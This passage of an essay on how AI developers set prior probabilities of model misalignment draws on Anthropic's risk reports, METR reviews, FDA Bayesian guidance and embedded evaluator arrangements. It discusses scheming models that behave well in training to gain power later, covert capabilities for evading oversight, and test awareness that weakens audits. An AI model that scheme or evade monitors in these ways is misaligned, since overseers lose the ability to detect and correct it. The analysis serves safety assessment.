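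Shared blind spots are a bigger problem. Suppose, generously, that Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 are so alike that either both have dangerous goals or neither does, and that the prior probability that both do is 20%. Each model gets a clean result from methods with a 90% detection rate. If the two results are independent, the probability of misalignment falls to 2.4% after Opus 4.5 and 0.25% after Opus 4.6. But the methods might instead always catch nine out of ten kinds of misalignment and never catch the tenth. The result for Opus 4.5 then rules out the nine detectable kinds, and the probability stays at 2.4% however many similar models pass.

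Salako and Zhao give the same warning about ordinary software in their work on correlated tests. Claude models probably fall between the two extremes. Researchers outside Anthropic also studied the earlier models, and users applied them in ways no test designer had planned, so not all the evidence shares one blind spot.

Three pieces of the evidence also depend on Opus 4.5. Its good behaviour supports the prior, it scored the training environments for Opus 4.6, and it graded some of the scenarios that tested whether Opus 4.6 would overlook misconduct by another copy of itself. If Opus 4.5 had hidden goals, all three would be suspect. Anthropic's human check covered the environments that the scan had missed, but METR does not describe a comparable check of every environment that Opus 4.5 scored.

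An assessor can also count some of the evidence behind METR's agreement twice. METR relied partly on the weeks Opus 4.6 had been in public use, and those weeks then become part of the record supporting the next model. An assessor of the next model may count them once, but should not then add METR's confidence as if it were independent evidence.

The number of earlier models roughly indicates how much confidence their record could justify on its own. Under the rule that Littlewood and Strigini applied to development methods, if ten earlier models were all certainly free of dangerous goals, the probability that the next model has them would be 1 in 12. Anthropic could reasonably reject the rule's uniform prior, but its case would then have to rest mainly on the arguments about training and deliberate misalignment.

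### From "very low" to "low"

In April 2026 Anthropic published an update for a more capable model, Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic still called the overall risk very low, but higher than for previous models, and said it would have to speed up work on safeguards to keep risks low. It also changed the heading "Prior expectations" to "Background expectations".

The August edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), which covers Mythos 5 and a slightly more capable internal model called Model 2, reorganised the argument. It now opens with the claim that models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to evade Anthropic's oversight methods. METR had marked a claim close to this one "uncertain" in March. The new order makes sense because the good record of earlier models is evidence about their goals only if they could not have hidden bad ones.

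The old prior survives in the claim that "unknown severe pervasive misalignment is very unlikely". "Pervasive" misalignment is the kind that appears across a broad range of inputs. Anthropic gives four supports for the claim, each with its own verbal probability:

| Ground | Anthropic's judgement of such misalignment |
|---|---|
| Experience with earlier Anthropic models | Unlikely |
| Experience with deliberately adversarial training | Somewhat unlikely |
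| The specific training of the new models | Somewhat unlikely |
| The alignment assessment | Unlikely |

Four moderate judgements can properly add up to a strong one, but how strong depends on the probability each started from. As an invented example, suppose "unlikely" means 10%, "somewhat unlikely" means 20%, and the four grounds are independent. If someone started each judgement at 50%, every ground lowers the odds considerably, and together they bring the probability of misalignment to about 0.08%. If they started at 20%, the two "somewhat unlikely" grounds change nothing, and the combined probability is 4.7%. The independence assumption is also doubtful, since covert capabilities could undermine several grounds at once.

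In *Anthropic Risk Report*, a claim-by-claim essay, Mowshowitz accepts that pervasive misalignment is very unlikely, on the assumption that Model 2 resembles other Claude models. He thinks Anthropic would probably know if misalignment were pervasive, but he is much less impressed by the assessment than Anthropic is. He argues that models' awareness of tests could undermine the assessment considerably, and would undermine it far more if the model were dangerously misaligned. The detection rate in the calculation above should be conditional on such misalignment, so his argument favours the lower figures.

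Mowshowitz also rejects Anthropic's claim that its safeguards are "somewhat likely" to limit the harm if a model has undetected pervasive misalignment. He argues that such a model would already have escaped detection, so the safeguards would probably work less well against it. Anthropic calculates risk by multiplying the probability of misalignment, the expected harm, and the fraction of harm that safeguards fail to prevent. If safeguards stop 90% of harm from misaligned models in general but only 50% from those that have escaped detection, using the general figure understates the risk by a factor of five.

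According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic concluded that its claims implied a very low risk but rated it "low" because of increased uncertainty. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that the company cited recent cybersecurity incidents as the reason for the change. Mowshowitz agrees with the higher rating. He also notes that Anthropic had rated the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment as low rather than very low, so the overall rating could hardly have been lower.

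The adjustment is sensible and resembles the allowance Bishop and colleagues made in 2011 for doubt about the argument, but its size is a matter of judgement. The four grounds for the prior were still in place, and a reader cannot tell whether Anthropic now thought that misalignment was more likely, that its detection methods were weaker, or both.

In September, after investigating the incidents, Anthropic wrote that its pre-release auditing had not revealed misalignment of this severity. This is mainly evidence about how well audits detect misalignment. If an assessor had thought it equally likely that such audits catch 90% or 50% of seriously misaligned models, a miss would be five times as likely under the lower figure, so the assessor's average detection rate would drop from 70% to about 57%. The probability of misalignment after a clean audit would then rise from 7.0% to 9.8% for someone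 with a 20% prior, and from 0.30% to 0.44% for someone with a 1% prior.

This probably overstates the effect on the prior in the August report. An audit can miss a fault that shows up only in particular circumstances and still be good at finding a goal that a model pursues everywhere. But the investigation also bears on Anthropic's argument from training incentives. The company could not identify a single root cause for some of the biased reasoning that Mythos 5 had shown. It found that such reasoning had become less common across its production models and suspected that newer training environments were responsible. If developers can't always trace bad behaviour back to training, they should not be too confident when they predict good behaviour from it.

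METR's review of the misalignment section followed in October. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, call their review relatively lightweight, and they worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, sums up that METR questioned the methodology but affirmed that the risk is low. METR's November review of another section, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), was similarly mixed. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research.

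METR has thus repeatedly endorsed Anthropic's conclusion while doubting part of the argument for it. This is reasonable if METR has its own grounds, such as its measurements of what the models can do. It also means METR's agreement about the level of risk does not validate the prior Anthropic used to reach that conclusion.

### Developers who state no prior

OpenAI and Google DeepMind do not appear to have published a comparable statement of how likely they thought their models were to be misaligned before assessment. OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta took part in the pilot exercise behind METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which examined misalignment risks from AI agents working inside the companies. However, the report presents METR's assessment and does not give the companies' priors.

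Researchers at Google DeepMind have worked on a different kind of argument, based on what models can do. In *Evaluating Frontier Models for Stealth and Situational Awareness* (2025), Mary Phuong and colleagues tested whether models had the skills to deceive their overseers and cause serious harm. A model without those skills doesn't pose this danger whatever its goals, so the argument requires no prior about goals. It still requires confidence that the tests reveal what the model can do, and it stops working once models acquire the skills.

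A company that releases a model without stating a prior may still be relying on one. Suppose it requires the probability of dangerous misalignment to be at most 0.1%, and its assessment has a 90% detection rate. Releasing the model after a clean result meets that requirement only if the company's prior was about 1% or less. With a 50% detection rate, the prior must have been at most 0.2%. Anthropic puts its prior expectations under a heading, so critics can at least find them and dispute them.

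### Rival priors: from 25% to 0.1%

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith argued for a much higher probability of one kind of misalignment in *Scheming AIs* (2023). He defines a scheming AI as one that performs well in training in order to gain power later. He put the probability of scheming at about 25% if developers use baseline machine-learning methods to train goal-directed AIs sophisticated enough to scheme.

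That condition matters when comparing his figure with Anthropic's prior. Someone who thought there was a 20% chance that Opus 4.6 met the condition would put the probability of scheming at 5%. Scheming is only one way for a model to have dangerous coherent goals, so the probability of any such goals should be somewhat higher. Schemers are also the models most likely to pass an assessment. With a detection rate of 50%, a clean result would reduce a probability of 25% to 14%, and one of 5% to 2.6%.

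One of Carlsmith's reasons for a high figure is a "counting argument". A model with almost any long-term goal, such as gaining money, influence or more copies of itself, could find it useful to behave well in training and wait. Far fewer goals are ones its developers intended. Carlsmith argued that if schemers' goals greatly outnumber the other goals that produce good training behaviour, training may well produce a schemer. He did not treat this as proof, and he also listed reasons for comfort, such as that schemers have to spend effort on extra reasoning, which might hurt their performance, and that scheming might not be a good way to gain power.

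Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope replied in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (2024) that a similar count would predict that neural networks never work on new data. For any set of training examples, far more functions fit the examples but fail on new data than fit them and work on new data too. Yet trained networks often do well on new data, because training does not choose among the functions at random. Belrose and Pope concluded that the probability of scheming arising spontaneously was perhaps 0.1% or less.

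Their parallel is a good objection to giving every possible goal the same weight. It doesn't show that the right probability is 0.1%, because training could favour schemers as easily as it disfavours them. Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic and one of the internal reviewers of its pilot report, objected that Belrose and Pope should instead have counted the settings of a network's parameters that produce each function, and considered which settings training tends to find. Counting this way can explain why networks generalise well, but it leaves open how likely schemers are.

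As with the ignorance priors for a reactor's failure rate, the answer depends on which possibilities one treats as equally likely, such as all goals or all parameter settings. Nobody has a neutral way of listing the possibilities, so a defensible prior has to include evidence about how training works.

Anthropic's experiments with deliberately misaligned models are evidence of that sort. They support a figure well below 25% for small departures from its normal training, but not one as low as 0.1%. With a 90% detection rate, a clean result lowers a prior of 25% to 3.2% and a prior of 0.1% to 0.01%.

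The records of older models do little to reduce the disagreement between these two people. Carlsmith's argument concerns models that understand their situation well enough to see that good behaviour in training could benefit them later. A model without this understanding will show no sign of scheming, whichever of the two is right. Newer models can provide better evidence, but only to the extent that an assessment would detect a scheming model that was trying to pass it.

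## Who should choose the prior, and how selective choice can be checked

Carlsmith put the probability of scheming about 250 times higher than Belrose and Pope did, though none of them was seeking approval for a model. A developer usually is seeking approval, and it also writes the safety case. If a slightly different prior would save months of testing, the developer has a reason to look for one.

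### How small choices add up

Suppose a company has built 12 protection systems by the same method. The engineering goal (ε) was a probability of failure on demand (pfd) of 1 in 2,000, which ten systems met and two missed. Under the rule that Littlewood and Strigini applied to development methods, the chance that the next system meets the goal is (10 + 1)/(12 + 2), or about 79%. The company uses this as its prior confidence (θ). It wants 95% confidence that the new system's pfd is at most 1 in 1,000, and it uses conservative Bayesian inference (CBI) to calculate how long to test the system.

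Each row of the table keeps the changes made in the rows above it.

| Choice | Failure-free demands needed |
|---|---|
| All 12 systems count, so θ is 79% | 3,288 |
| The two failures came from "an older process" and don't count, so θ is 92% | 1,093 |
| The goal was really 1 in 10,000, with θ still at 92% | 607 |
| 90% confidence is enough | none |

The company could defend every step. The two failures may have come from a process it has abandoned, and plenty of decision-makers accept 90% confidence. The weakest step is the change of goal, because a record of meeting 1 in 2,000 doesn't show that the same systems met 1 in 10,000. A reviewer who saw only the final version couldn't know that the first version required 3,288 demands.

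The company has more freedom if it states a complete prior instead of using CBI. After 1,000 clean demands, three priors meant to express ignorance gave 63%, 84% and 97% confidence in the same bound. The company can also choose which result to report. After the 607 demands in the third row, it can say that it is 95% sure the pfd is at most 1 in 1,000. Under the same prior, the system has only about a 35% chance of handling its next 10,000 demands without a failure. Both statements are correct, but the company will probably prefer to report the first.

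Choosing a prior selectively is easier once the test results are known. A company that has run out of time after 500 failure-free demands can calculate that it needs a θ of 92.4%, then look for a reference class that gives that value.

### Motive, opportunity and evidence

There appears to be no documented case of an AI developer or a car company choosing a prior in order to pass. Anthropic raised its published rating from "very low" to "low", which a company adjusting its assumptions to look good would be unlikely to do. But the lack of documented cases is only weak evidence that this doesn't happen, because few developers state a prior at all, and outsiders can't see which alternatives a developer considered and dropped.

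Medicine has better evidence about a similar temptation, selective reporting, because researchers there register in advance what they will measure. In *COMPare* (2019), Goldacre and colleagues checked 67 trials in leading journals against their registered plans, and 58 had discrepancies serious enough for a letter of correction, such as missing outcomes or new ones added without explanation. Some of this was surely carelessness, but the result suggests that selective reporting is common even among people who know that others can check.

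The developer also has a good claim to choose the prior. It knows how it trained the system, what went wrong and which tests it abandoned. An outsider who ignores this information may choose a prior that is far too pessimistic, and users then wait longer for a safe system. Regulators have incentives of their own, because the public blames them more readily for approving a dangerous product than for delaying a good one.

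Still, the developer's better knowledge is a reason for it to share its evidence, and others can use that evidence without accepting the developer's probability estimate. Barrett and colleagues point out that third parties struggle to trust probabilities that a developer reached by subjective or opaque reasoning. They also note that standards in aviation and the car industry set how much assurance a given level of risk requires. Frontier AI has no such standards, so developers decide for themselves how much assurance is enough.

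### Sceptical and enthusiastic priors

Statisticians who monitor clinical trials have to decide whether good early results justify stopping. *Bayesian Approaches to Randomized Trials* (Spiegelhalter, Freedman and Parmar, 1994) proposed analysing the same data under two opposed priors. The sceptical prior is centred on no benefit and gives only a 5% chance that the treatment achieves the improvement its supporters hope for. The enthusiastic prior is centred on that improvement and gives a 5% chance that the treatment does nothing or does harm. The trial stops for success only if the results would convince someone who held the sceptical prior, and for failure only if they would lead someone who held the enthusiastic prior to give up on the treatment.

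Suppose supporters hope that a treatment will raise the recovery rate by 10 percentage points. The trial finds exactly that, with a standard error of 5 points. The sceptic is then 94% sure that the treatment helps, and the enthusiast 99.5% sure. If a trial with four times as many patients gives the same estimate, both are more than 99.9% sure.

The doubtful and confident assessors of the reactor software, with a θ of 10% and 90% respectively, are a similar pair. A regulator could refuse approval until the doubtful assessor reached 95% confidence, which takes 5,710 clean demands. In medicine, the hoped-for benefit provides a natural scale for a sceptical prior, but failure rates have no such convention. A θ of 1% is also sceptical, and it raises the requirement to 8,373 clean demands.

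Showing results under both a sceptical and an optimistic prior works badly where the data are weak. If Carlsmith's 25% is the sceptical prior for scheming, an assessment has to detect 99.7% of schemers for a clean result to bring the probability down to 0.1%. Under Belrose and Pope's prior, the probability is already that low without any assessment. Showing both results is honest and makes clear that the evidence hasn't settled the matter, but somebody still has to decide whether the system is safe enough.

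### Fixing the prior before the test

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has the most developed rules about who may use which prior. Its 2010 guidance on Bayesian trials of medical devices advises companies to agree on the prior with the agency before the study begins. Devices suit Bayesian trials because their effects are mostly physical and local, so data on an earlier model can be good evidence about a slightly modified one. The guidance is more cautious about priors based on expert opinion, and warns that approval may be at risk if the agency's advisers disagree with those opinions.

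The FDA extended the approach to medicines in a draft, *Use of Bayesian Methodology in Clinical Trials of Drug and Biological Products* (2026). The draft permits Bayesian methods, but Ji (2026) argues in *Regulatory Expectations for Bayesian Methods in Drug and Biologic Clinical Trials* that its main message is that companies have to justify their priors and success criteria, and show in advance how the design is likely to perform.

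Several of the draft's recommendations are aimed squarely at selective choice:

- The company writes down its criteria for including earlier studies before it searches for them.
- It describes every source it left out and explains why.
- It includes evidence that favours scepticism, and explains how it avoided picking the most favourable studies.
- In some cases, it settles how heavily to rely on earlier trials before it has seen their results.
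- It repeats the analysis under other reasonable priors.

Under these rules, the company in the example above would have had to list the two missing systems. The rules are only recommendations, and the FDA states that companies may use other approaches that satisfy the law. But the agency can refuse to approve a drug, so companies have a strong reason to follow its recommendations.

A prior that survives this process can count as substantial evidence. The makers of Rebyota, a treatment for recurrent gut infection, formally combined an earlier trial with their final one, and the FDA approved the product in 2022. Such borrowing can go too far. The FDA notes that if a company used adult results as the prior for a trial in children without discounting them, the adult data would often meet the success criteria alone, regardless of the children's results. AI developers face the same problem when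 they rely on a previous model's record to argue that a new model is safe.

The usual solution is to discount the earlier data, although no calculation can establish the right discount. Suppose the old version of a protection system handled 10,000 demands without failure. The company counts each as a fifth of a demand on the new version and starts from a uniform prior. The old record is then worth 2,000 demands, and the new version must handle 994 more demands without failure to give 95% confidence that its probability of failure on demand is at most 1 in 1,000. If each old demand counts as three-tenths, the new version needs no demands of its own.

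The draft also discusses priors that automatically discount the old data when the new data conflict with them. One version mixes two priors, weighted by the probability that the old record applies. This works well when the new data can conflict with the old, as trial results can, but it can be misleading for rare failures. Suppose the company gives a 50% chance that the old record of 10,000 demands applies in full, and otherwise uses the uniform prior. After only 100 clean demands on the new version, the probability that the old record applies rises to 99%, and so does confidence in the bound.

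That happens because the uniform prior puts most of its weight on terrible systems, which would have failed at once. If the other 50% goes on a probability of failure on demand just above 1 in 1,000, the same 100 demands raise confidence only to 52%. A company could follow the draft's procedures carefully and still get the first answer, unless a reviewer asked what the company had assumed for the case where the old record doesn't apply.

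A developer of AI models could fix its prior in advance by depositing a dated statement with an outside reviewer. The statement would have to specify θ, the reference class, the detection rate the developer expects of its tests, and what results would change its mind. Timing is difficult because engineers watch a model throughout training and already know a good deal about how it behaves by the time formal assessment starts. The statement would have to come before training or list what the developer had already seen. Even then, a developer with several candidate models could fix a prior for each and publish only the safety case that went well.

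A more basic obstacle, which Cotra (2026) observes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, is that AI companies don't make structured, standardised claims about risk that anyone could cleanly verify or refute. If a company wrote a year ago that a harm was "relatively unlikely", it would still be hard to hold the company to such a vague claim.

### Scoring the experts

If the prior has to rest on judgement, a regulator can at least test whose judgement is good. In *Experts in Uncertainty* (1991), the mathematician Roger Cooke describes a method that asks experts the real questions along with others whose answers the organisers know or will soon learn. For each quantity, an expert gives a central estimate and a range that should contain the truth 90% of the time. Experts get more weight in the final answer if their ranges are narrow and contain the truth about that often, and no weight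 if their ranges miss too often.

In *Cross Validation for the Classical Model of Structured Expert Judgment* (2017), Colson and Cooke compared weighting experts by performance with weighting them equally, using data from 33 professional studies. They set the weights using some of the questions with known answers and tested them on the rest. Performance weighting did better in 26 of the 33 studies.

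This is good evidence for the method in general, and using the method would make it harder for a developer to pack a panel with optimists. But suitable test questions are hard to find. They need to resemble the real one, and nobody can write many questions with known answers about whether advanced models had hidden goals. Questions about next year's benchmark scores would be easy to mark, but an expert could do well on them and still know little about misalignment.

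Short tests also can't distinguish the levels of confidence that safety cases need. An expert whose "99% sure" statements are true only 95% of the time has a 36% chance of getting 20 out of 20 right, compared with 82% for a calibrated expert. A perfect score therefore little more than doubles the odds that the expert is the calibrated one. The organisers also choose the panel and the questions, which gives them some influence over the result. In some cases, the FDA suggests using formal elicitation to decide how much to borrow from earlier trials. It asks companies to consult it first and specify the method in advance.

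### Pooling two opinions

Elicitation usually gives the organisers several different answers. Averaging is the obvious way to combine them, but probabilities can be averaged in more than one way, and one method can require years more test driving than another to support the same safety claim.

In the driverless car example, the developers aimed to make the car 100 times safer than human drivers. Before the test, one assessor is 99% sure they succeeded and another is 50% sure. The regulator wants 95% confidence that the car is at least as safe as a human driver. If each decided alone, the first assessor would require no driving and the second would require 273 million miles without a death.

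The simple average of their probabilities is 74.5%, and the requirement is then about 173 million miles. The other common method averages the logarithms of their odds. The odds are 99 to 1 and 1 to 1, so the pooled odds are √99 to 1, or about 10 to 1. That is a probability of 91%, and the requirement falls to about 60 million miles. RAND's fleet of 100 cars would take about five years to drive the difference.

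Averaging log-odds gives the same answer whether the assessors pool their views before or after the test. With simple averaging, the two assessors need 173 million miles to reach 95% if they average before updating, but 205 million if they update separately and then average.

But averaging log-odds gives far more influence to an assessor who exaggerates. If the confident assessor claims 99.9% instead of 99%, the average passes the threshold and the car needs no test. Under simple averaging, the same exaggeration cuts the required testing by only about 2 million miles. A sceptical assessor can exploit log-odds just as well, and can block approval permanently by setting θ to zero. Where the parties have a stake in the result, simple averaging looks safer, despite its awkward mathematics.

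Averaging can hide why the two assessors disagree, which is what the regulator most needs to know. If the confident assessor has seen strong evidence that the other hasn't, the doubtful one should move to 99% after seeing it, and any average is too cautious. If the 99% is only optimism, the average is too generous. The regulator should therefore ask for the evidence before averaging.

### Reporting the prior a reader would need

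In reverse-Bayes analysis, the analyst avoids choosing θ by starting from the verdict and working backwards to the prior that would justify it. The statistician I. J. Good suggested the idea in 1950, and Held, Matthews and colleagues (2022) review its modern uses in *Reverse-Bayes Methods for Evidence Assessment and Research Synthesis*. One use is to calculate how sceptical a reader would have to be to remain unconvinced by a promising trial result.

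For a failure-free test, the calculation divides the required odds by the factor the test contributes. The table gives the smallest θ that would let an assessor using CBI reach 95% confidence that the pfd is at most 1 in 1,000.

| Failure-free demands | θ needed if the goal was 1 in 10,000 | θ needed if the goal was 1 in 2,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95% | 95% |
| 1,000 | 89% | 92% |
| 3,000 | 56% | 81% |
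| 5,000 | 17% | 61% |
| 10,000 | 0.2% | 11% |

A developer who publishes such a table gives up the chance to pick θ, because readers can supply their own. The table also shows how much of the final confidence comes from the prior. A company's report of "95% confidence after 1,000 clean demands" is less impressive once readers learn that reaching 95% required being 89% sure of a stricter claim before the test.

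The same approach would suit misalignment. A company could publish the highest prior probability of dangerous goals at which its conclusion still holds, such as the 1% in the earlier example with a 90% detection rate, and wouldn't have to defend a number for "relatively unlikely". Critics could then debate whether the probability is at most 1%.

Reverse-Bayes analysis has two main weaknesses. The developer still chooses ε and the model of the test, and those choices matter, as the difference between the columns shows. A wrong detection rate would make the published prior wrong too. The analysis also doesn't produce a decision, because a regulator who reads that the claim requires a θ of 89% still has to judge whether 89% is reasonable. Even so, it takes little work, needs nobody's permission, and leaves the least room for selective choice of θ.

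### Making weak applicants pay

Economists suggest that a regulator can set rules under which only a company with a good product would want to apply, so the regulator doesn't have to ask what the company believes.

Tetenov (2016), in *An Economic Theory of Statistical Testing*, considers a company that knows more about its product than the regulator does and has to pay for a trial. Suppose the trial costs $10 million and approval is worth $200 million. If bad products pass 5% of the time, a company with a bad product can expect approval to bring in $10 million on average, just enough to cover the trial. At any lower pass rate, the company would expect to lose money, so it doesn't apply. The highest safe pass rate for bad products is therefore the cost of the trial divided by the value of approval. Tetenov estimates this rate at around 15% for an average late-stage drug trial, which is much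 more lenient than the usual 2.5%.

Bates, Jordan and colleagues (2023), in *Incentive-Theoretic Bayesian Inference for Collaborative Science*, use the same reasoning to learn about the company's private prior. In this example, a company that applies must think it has at least a 5% chance of approval, or it would expect to lose money by applying. If bad products pass with probability α, the chance that an approved product is bad is at most α divided by that 5%, so an α of 0.25% keeps this chance to at most 5%. For a claimed bound of 1 failure in 1,000 demands, an α of 0.25% requires 5,989 demands without a failure. The regulator never has to state its own prior.

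The method becomes very strict when tests are cheap compared with the value of approval. If an AI company spends $10 million on an assessment and a release is worth $10 billion, applying makes sense even with a 0.1% chance of approval. The regulator then needs an α of 0.005%, which requires 9,899 demands without a failure. A good system, with a probability of failure on demand of 1 in 10,000, would fail that test 63% of the time.

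Requiring a deposit allows a shorter test. If the company also forfeits $1 billion when its system fails, it should apply only if it thinks its chance of success is at least 9.2%. The test then shrinks to 5,381 demands, and the good system passes more often than not.

The guarantee holds only under the company's own beliefs. The scheme deters a company that knows its product is weak, but a company that mistakenly believes in its product will still pay the deposit and apply. That may be the more common case in frontier AI, where many people at the leading developers seem to believe what their safety reports say. The scheme also needs somebody with the power to withhold approval and keep the deposit.

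### Who reviews frontier developers in late 2026

No such authority routinely reviewed frontier models in late 2026. Instead, developers had begun to invite outside evaluators, on terms the companies negotiated themselves. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledged in September that there were no standards for what these evaluators should see or how they should report, and no settled way to fund them.

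In October, Anthropic gave a team from METR access similar to an employee's. Anthropic says in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious actors or competitors, so it shows the information to evaluators who report their conclusions. Six METR staff work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment, and Anthropic can require them to redact certain sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic can't veto their conclusions.

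OpenAI followed in November with four assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* sets out protocols for scope, disputes, conflicts of interest and the timing of publication. The table compares four of the arrangements at the two companies.

| Evaluator | Company | Arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| METR | Anthropic | Six staff with employee-like access |
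| Accenture | Anthropic | Tests models and safeguards, and assesses alignment |
| Apollo Research | OpenAI | Six staff for four months, with access limited to an agreed scope |
| Transluce | OpenAI | Six weeks on site, reviewing internal alignment tests |

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) lists among its questions whether training gives models an incentive to subvert their developers' control. Anthropic's case for a low prior includes a claim about whether its own training does this, which outsiders have had little chance to test. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a study of how well OpenAI's tests capture deception and similar behaviour, which should help readers judge the detection rate.

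OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged "employee level" access, but the pilot appears much more restrictive, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, agrees that the pilot doesn't meet the pledge, though he welcomes the pilot and thinks the assessors are well chosen.

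Control over publication matters more for selective choice than the number of desks. Before the deals were final, both companies sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, according to people who spoke to Reuters for *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026). The companies worried about trade secrets, but one source pointed out that the information a company most wants to protect can be what an evaluator needs to judge the risk.

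In METR's first report under the new terms, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluators could freely state their main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Readers therefore see METR's posterior but can't tell how much of it came from the evidence and how much from METR's prior. They do know that evidence was redacted, because METR had the right to disclose redactions and described the important ones. Apollo Research secured a similar right to explain the limits of its work at OpenAI.

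OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them, according to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026). This is sensible for a security hole. But a repaired fault is still evidence for judging the next model, just as an early failure of reactor software was, so the published report should count it.

Anthropic is funding Accenture's evaluation of Anthropic, and Stanciuc (2026) notes in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that the company itself thinks pooled or government money would be better. Both developers also pick their evaluators. A developer may choose even an honest evaluator because its prior is already close to the developer's own, and a company that can choose among several reviewers can select a prior without writing one down.

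The law did little to change this. Companies pledged in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence to work with outside auditors or evaluators, but the accord isn't a statute. Government testing could be optional too. In September, Anthropic declined to submit its latest model to a leading British AI safety institute, according to *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026). California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (2025) requires large developers to disclose how far they used outside evaluators, but doesn't require them to use any.

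The EU comes closest to requiring independent review. Its voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI (2025) commits companies that sign it to have independent outside evaluators assess their riskiest models, unless a model is similar to one already shown to be safe or no qualified evaluator can be found. The AI Act (2024) goes further in one respect by letting the European Commission evaluate a general-purpose model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and fine a company that refuses access. The Act doesn't require such a review before every release, but when the Commission does appoint experts, the developer neither chooses nor pays them.
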